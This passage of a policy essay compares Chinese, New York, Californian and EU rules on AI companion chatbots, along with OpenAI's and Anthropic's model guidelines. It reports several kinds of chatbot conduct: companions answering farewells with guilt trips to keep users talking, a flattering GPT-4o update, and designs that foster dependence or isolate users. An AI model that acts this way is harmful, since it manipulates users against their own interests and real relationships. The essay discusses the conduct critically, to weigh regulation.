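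One article of China's AI companion rules forbids pandering to users in a way that makes them dependent and damages their real relationships. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats these as separate offences, but City-Yuwa's translation and Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), join them. If a provider has to do both to break the article, a companion could make a user dependent without breaking it, as long as it didn't damage her real relationships. Regulators can close a service that refuses to comply, but fines under these rules stop at 200,000 yuan, about $30,000.

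No article forbids an adult to have an AI boyfriend, but Tencent removed user-made characters from its Yuanbao app on 30 June. According to *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*, Alibaba's Qwen followed on 10 July and ByteDance's Doubao on 15 July. Doubao users could read their old conversations until 15 October but could not recover them after that. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba blamed uncertainty, because regulators had not yet published detailed standards. Users replied that the companies could have checked identities or charged for access instead.

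ByteDance directed its users to Maoxiang, a separate companion app, and smaller companies' apps kept running, so adults lost particular companions but could still find others. The companies that removed companions went further than the rule's text required. A vague rule encourages companies to do this if companions earn them little and a violation could endanger their main app.

New York's Article 47 requires companies to tell every user of an AI companion that it isn't human. New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires this notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, though the opening notice isn't required more than once a day. New York State Senate's *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) also requires companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal users and referring them to crisis services.

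Article 48, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, limits the product itself. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve features that companies may not offer to minors. For example, a chatbot may not claim to have human emotions, flatter the user, imply a personal relationship, or use what the user said about personal matters in an earlier session. Removing these features takes away most of what makes a chatbot a companion. The law also covers general assistants, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service.

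Adults keep these features only if the company has checked their age, and it can't just take their word for it. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to an earlier version because this puts all users behind an age check. The check burdens adults, but much less than a ban would, and companies must offer at least one method that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to them. The law's wording may cause more trouble. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, the policy analyst Justine Gluck asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The law doesn't define flattery, so a company might not know whether its chatbot can praise a pupil's essay.

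California's SB 243 requires companies to disclose that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve state laws it compared require some disclosure, and ten add stronger protections for minors. In September 2026, California also passed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits.

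The proposed EU KIDS Act would also leave adults alone. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the Act targets designs that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Without that exception, the rule that stops a chatbot from bringing up a child's favourite song would also stop it from using the fact that he talked about suicide the night before. Roeingh also notes that the proposal doesn't expressly cover training, although training on approval may be what makes a chatbot so agreeable.

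Most of these rules use age to decide who needs protection. Age is fairly easy to check, and few people object to paternalism towards children. But a recently widowed man of 50 may be in more danger than a cheerful 17-year-old. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, propose that China also take users' mental state into account. Companies would then have to assess their users' mental health, and would learn from the results which users were easiest to keep.

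### Guarding behaviour but not preferences

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, and if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

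Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, argue that the Act protects people's behaviour but not their preferences. They were commenting on the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, but the final text also refers to behaviour. They point out that a system could change what someone wants now, and the harmful behaviour might follow only much later. Systems that learn people's preferences also tend to change them, because each adjustment to a user affects what the user does and comes to like. They therefore want the Act to ban systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences too.

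Suppose a companion app spends a year making a man less interested in other people, and he then turns down an invitation to his best friend's wedding. His refusal is behaviour, so the Act could in principle apply. But when he refuses, he knows all the relevant facts and really would rather stay at home. A regulator would have to show that the app had impaired his decision months before he made it. She would also have to show significant harm, which a lawyer could dispute on hedonist grounds because the man enjoyed his evening at home.

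A ban on distorting preferences would address this case more directly, but it would also need to distinguish distortion from education. The word "purposefully" is also a problem, since a feed can learn to form a habit in its users without anyone intending it. Franklin and colleagues respond by defining intent through a system's behaviour. On their definition, a system aims at an outcome if it had other actions available, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will lead there, and benefits from that outcome. An app that lengthens a woman's sessions by two minutes a week could meet all four conditions. Proving that the app predicted the result would require access to the system, and the company controls that access.

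They also point out that manipulation need not be hidden. A person can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it. This matters for AI companions, because a chatbot that begs someone not to leave does so openly.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers' own rules can govern private conversations that inspectors will never read. In its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them not to flatter or psychologically manipulate users. In October 2025 it added a section on respecting real-world ties, meant to discourage anything that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Users cannot switch this section off, but OpenAI also says it wants to give them as much freedom to customise the assistant as safety allows.

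In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. We go back to such a person because they do us good, not out of compulsion. Claude may give a lonely person emotional support while helping them find other sources of it, and Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If a legal activity endangers only the person who chooses it, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. Anthropic also rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses reason. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic takes that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

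These aims conflict when an adult wants the dependence. Suppose a woman tells her chatbot that she has thought it over and wants it to be her only confidant and to stop mentioning her sister. The chatbot could respect her choice by doing as she asks, or try to limit her dependence by bringing up her sister again. OpenAI's rule about real-world ties should take precedence, since she can't waive it. Claude would have to judge whether, on reflection, she would endorse her reliance, and she says she has reflected and endorses it. But if months of conversation with the chatbot produced that answer, it is no better evidence than a lotus-eater's would be.

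The chatbot could handle this conflict openly by telling her that it will sometimes mention her sister because it thinks she may need her. She could then argue, put up with it or leave. This would still put some pressure on her, but she could see it, which makes it better than quietly steering her back towards her sister. Quiet steering would fail Anthropic's test of disclosure.

Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec already warned against sycophancy when the company released its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The rules also don't remove the commercial conflict. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that its goal was not to hold people's attention, but a company that sells subscriptions still loses money when people decide they no longer need its product.

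### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users had grown attached to the older model's warmth, and their protests led OpenAI to restore it for paying subscribers within days. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people depended on for their work. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That would be 800,000 people if ChatGPT had about 800 million users. Some of them petitioned to keep it.

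One can argue that the withdrawal respected these users. They had signed up for a chatbot, and few of them had agreed to become attached to it. OpenAI had trained the model partly on people's approval, which may have helped to produce the attachment, so users' wish to keep the model is weak evidence that it was good for them. Altman wrote that it would be bad if people felt better after talking to ChatGPT while it nudged them, without their knowledge, away from their longer-term well-being. Withdrawing a product also differs from operating on someone's brain, as the humanoids did in "With Folded Hands". OpenAI stopped supplying a model, gave users two weeks to prepare, and left them with newer models they could make warmer. A doctor may decline to turn up a patient's voltage, and a company has no greater duty to run a model forever.

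But many of these users were competent adults who knew what GPT-4o was. Some used it for writing, and others had deliberately shaped a companion over many months. Treating every protest as a symptom of dependence would dismiss their reasons without considering them, just as Metzinger's machine could dismiss any human objection as existence bias. Users also could not take GPT-4o elsewhere, because OpenAI controls the only copies. On the republican view, they had been at the company's mercy from the start, though they only discovered this in August.

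OpenAI said it made the final withdrawal because of low use, so by Dworkin's definition the withdrawal was not paternalism. The complaint about being overruled therefore applies better to how OpenAI withdrew the model than to the withdrawal itself. A company that has encouraged people to form an attachment owes them fair warning and a way to keep their records. OpenAI gave no warning in August but did in February. China's rules now require advance notice where possible, but Doubao's users got ten days, which was very little for people who had spent years with a companion.

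### Do bans deepen loneliness?

Li Linlin, a 24-year-old Chinese woman, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years. In *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026), she said it was as if their parents had forced them apart. Song Wenxin, a designer who was not strongly attached to AI, pointed out that not everyone has people to turn to. When she moved to Chengdu for her first job, she knew nobody her own age and needed someone who would put up with her, "and AI did the work".

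Banning AI companions does the most harm to people who have little other company. Someone with a husband and five friends would lose a pastime, but a housebound widow may lose the only conversation of her day. She would lose it immediately, while new friendships would take months to form and might never come. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied how users reacted when Replika removed erotic role play from its companion app. Many felt that their companion had become someone else, and they mourned it.

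Grief shows that people lost something they valued, but it doesn't show that they would have been lonelier in the long run without it, since people also grieve when bad relationships end. There is only weak evidence that companions relieve loneliness over several weeks, and only weak evidence that they cause it. In China, Doubao's users lost their characters while users of smaller apps kept theirs. Researchers could learn more by comparing the two groups' loneliness and contact with friends over the following year, though they would have to account for people who switched apps. Just Security warns that such switching could move users to the services that have been slowest to comply.

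The objection is strongest against sudden, complete bans. It is much weaker against a rule that an AI companion may not beg someone to stay, because a lonely person can still have its company.

### Measures short of a ban

Four milder measures leave the decision with the user. Each blocks some routes around consent better than others.

| Measure | *Imposing the pleasure* | *Engineering a yes* | *Wearing down refusal* | *Changing the person* |
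|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time reminders | No | No | Slightly | No |
| Limits people set for themselves | No | No | Yes, while the limit holds | Partly, if set early |
| Easy exit | Only if they know about it | Lets them undo the yes | Yes, against pressure to stay | No, because they no longer want to leave |
| Periodic review | Could reveal it | Could correct it | Partly | Partly, after a long enough break |

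None of these measures prevents a company or an AI from imposing the pleasure on people. That should be prohibited outright. The prohibition would overrule no willing adult, because anyone who wants the pleasure could still ask for it.

Alex Bores, a sponsor of Article 48, defended reminders in WSKG's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He said that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment. Lin Jing, a Chinese student, told the Global Times that she had become attached to an AI and that the new pop-ups help her keep track of time. These two accounts are a lawmaker's theory and one user's experience. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that telling people their companion isn't human could distress those who turned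 to it because they had nobody else.

Better evidence comes from gambling. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied a message that appeared after 1,000 slot machine games in a row (*Is "Pop-up" Messaging in Online Slot Machine Gambling Effective as a Responsible Gambling Strategy?*). Nine times as many players stopped at that point as before the message was introduced, but they were still few.

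Whether a reminder appears also depends on how people divide up their time. The woman whose companion gradually persuaded her to spend 228 minutes a day with it might split that time into four 57-minute sessions. China's two-hour reminder would then never appear, and New York's would appear only at the start of the day. A reminder based on her total minutes for the day would still appear.

Limits that people set for themselves have better support, and they don't overrule anyone. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some American smartphone users an app that let them cap their own use of social media and similar apps from the next day. These users used those apps about 16% less over 12 weeks, without being paid to cut back. The delay matters because the woman with the electrode in 1986 got her device back as soon as she demanded it.

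Compulsory limits may work less well. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell in the part of the industry they studied after China restricted minors' video game time in 2019. Their data covered players of all ages, so they could have missed a change among minors. Young people also get around such rules. Zhou Qi, a ninth-grade student quoted in the Global Times, said that adult mode on her companion app has no time limit and she can easily send more than 1,000 messages in one session.

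China's rules require companies to offer time limits only in the mode for minors. Lawmakers could require companion apps to offer adults a time limit too, with a one-day wait before a user can raise it. This would help people who distrust their future selves without affecting anyone else, but it would not protect someone who sees no danger until after their wishes have changed.

Making it easy to leave addresses a known problem. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps and found that the chatbot answered around 40% of them with an emotional tactic, such as a guilt trip or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments, such replies kept people talking up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye, mainly out of anger or curiosity rather than enjoyment. China's rule on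 leaving forbids such tactics for adults as well as minors. It takes away very little that anyone would choose to keep, except from the few users who want a companion that pleads with them, and they could ask for that in advance.

Of the four, only periodic review has much chance of detecting that a service has changed the person, and nobody seems to have tested it on companion apps. The closest evidence comes from *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), in which Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks. They became slightly happier, spent more time with friends and family, and afterwards used Facebook considerably less than people who had not taken the break. Some may have discovered they wanted it less than they had thought, though a month away could also have changed their tastes.

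A company could ask a man who signs up for an AI companion to agree to take a month off after the first year, followed by an independent review of whether his aims have changed. If he later refuses to take the break, the reviewer can remind him of what he agreed to but should not lock him out unless he asked for that at the start. If he takes the break, sees his friends, and still decides to go back, stopping him would mean overruling him.
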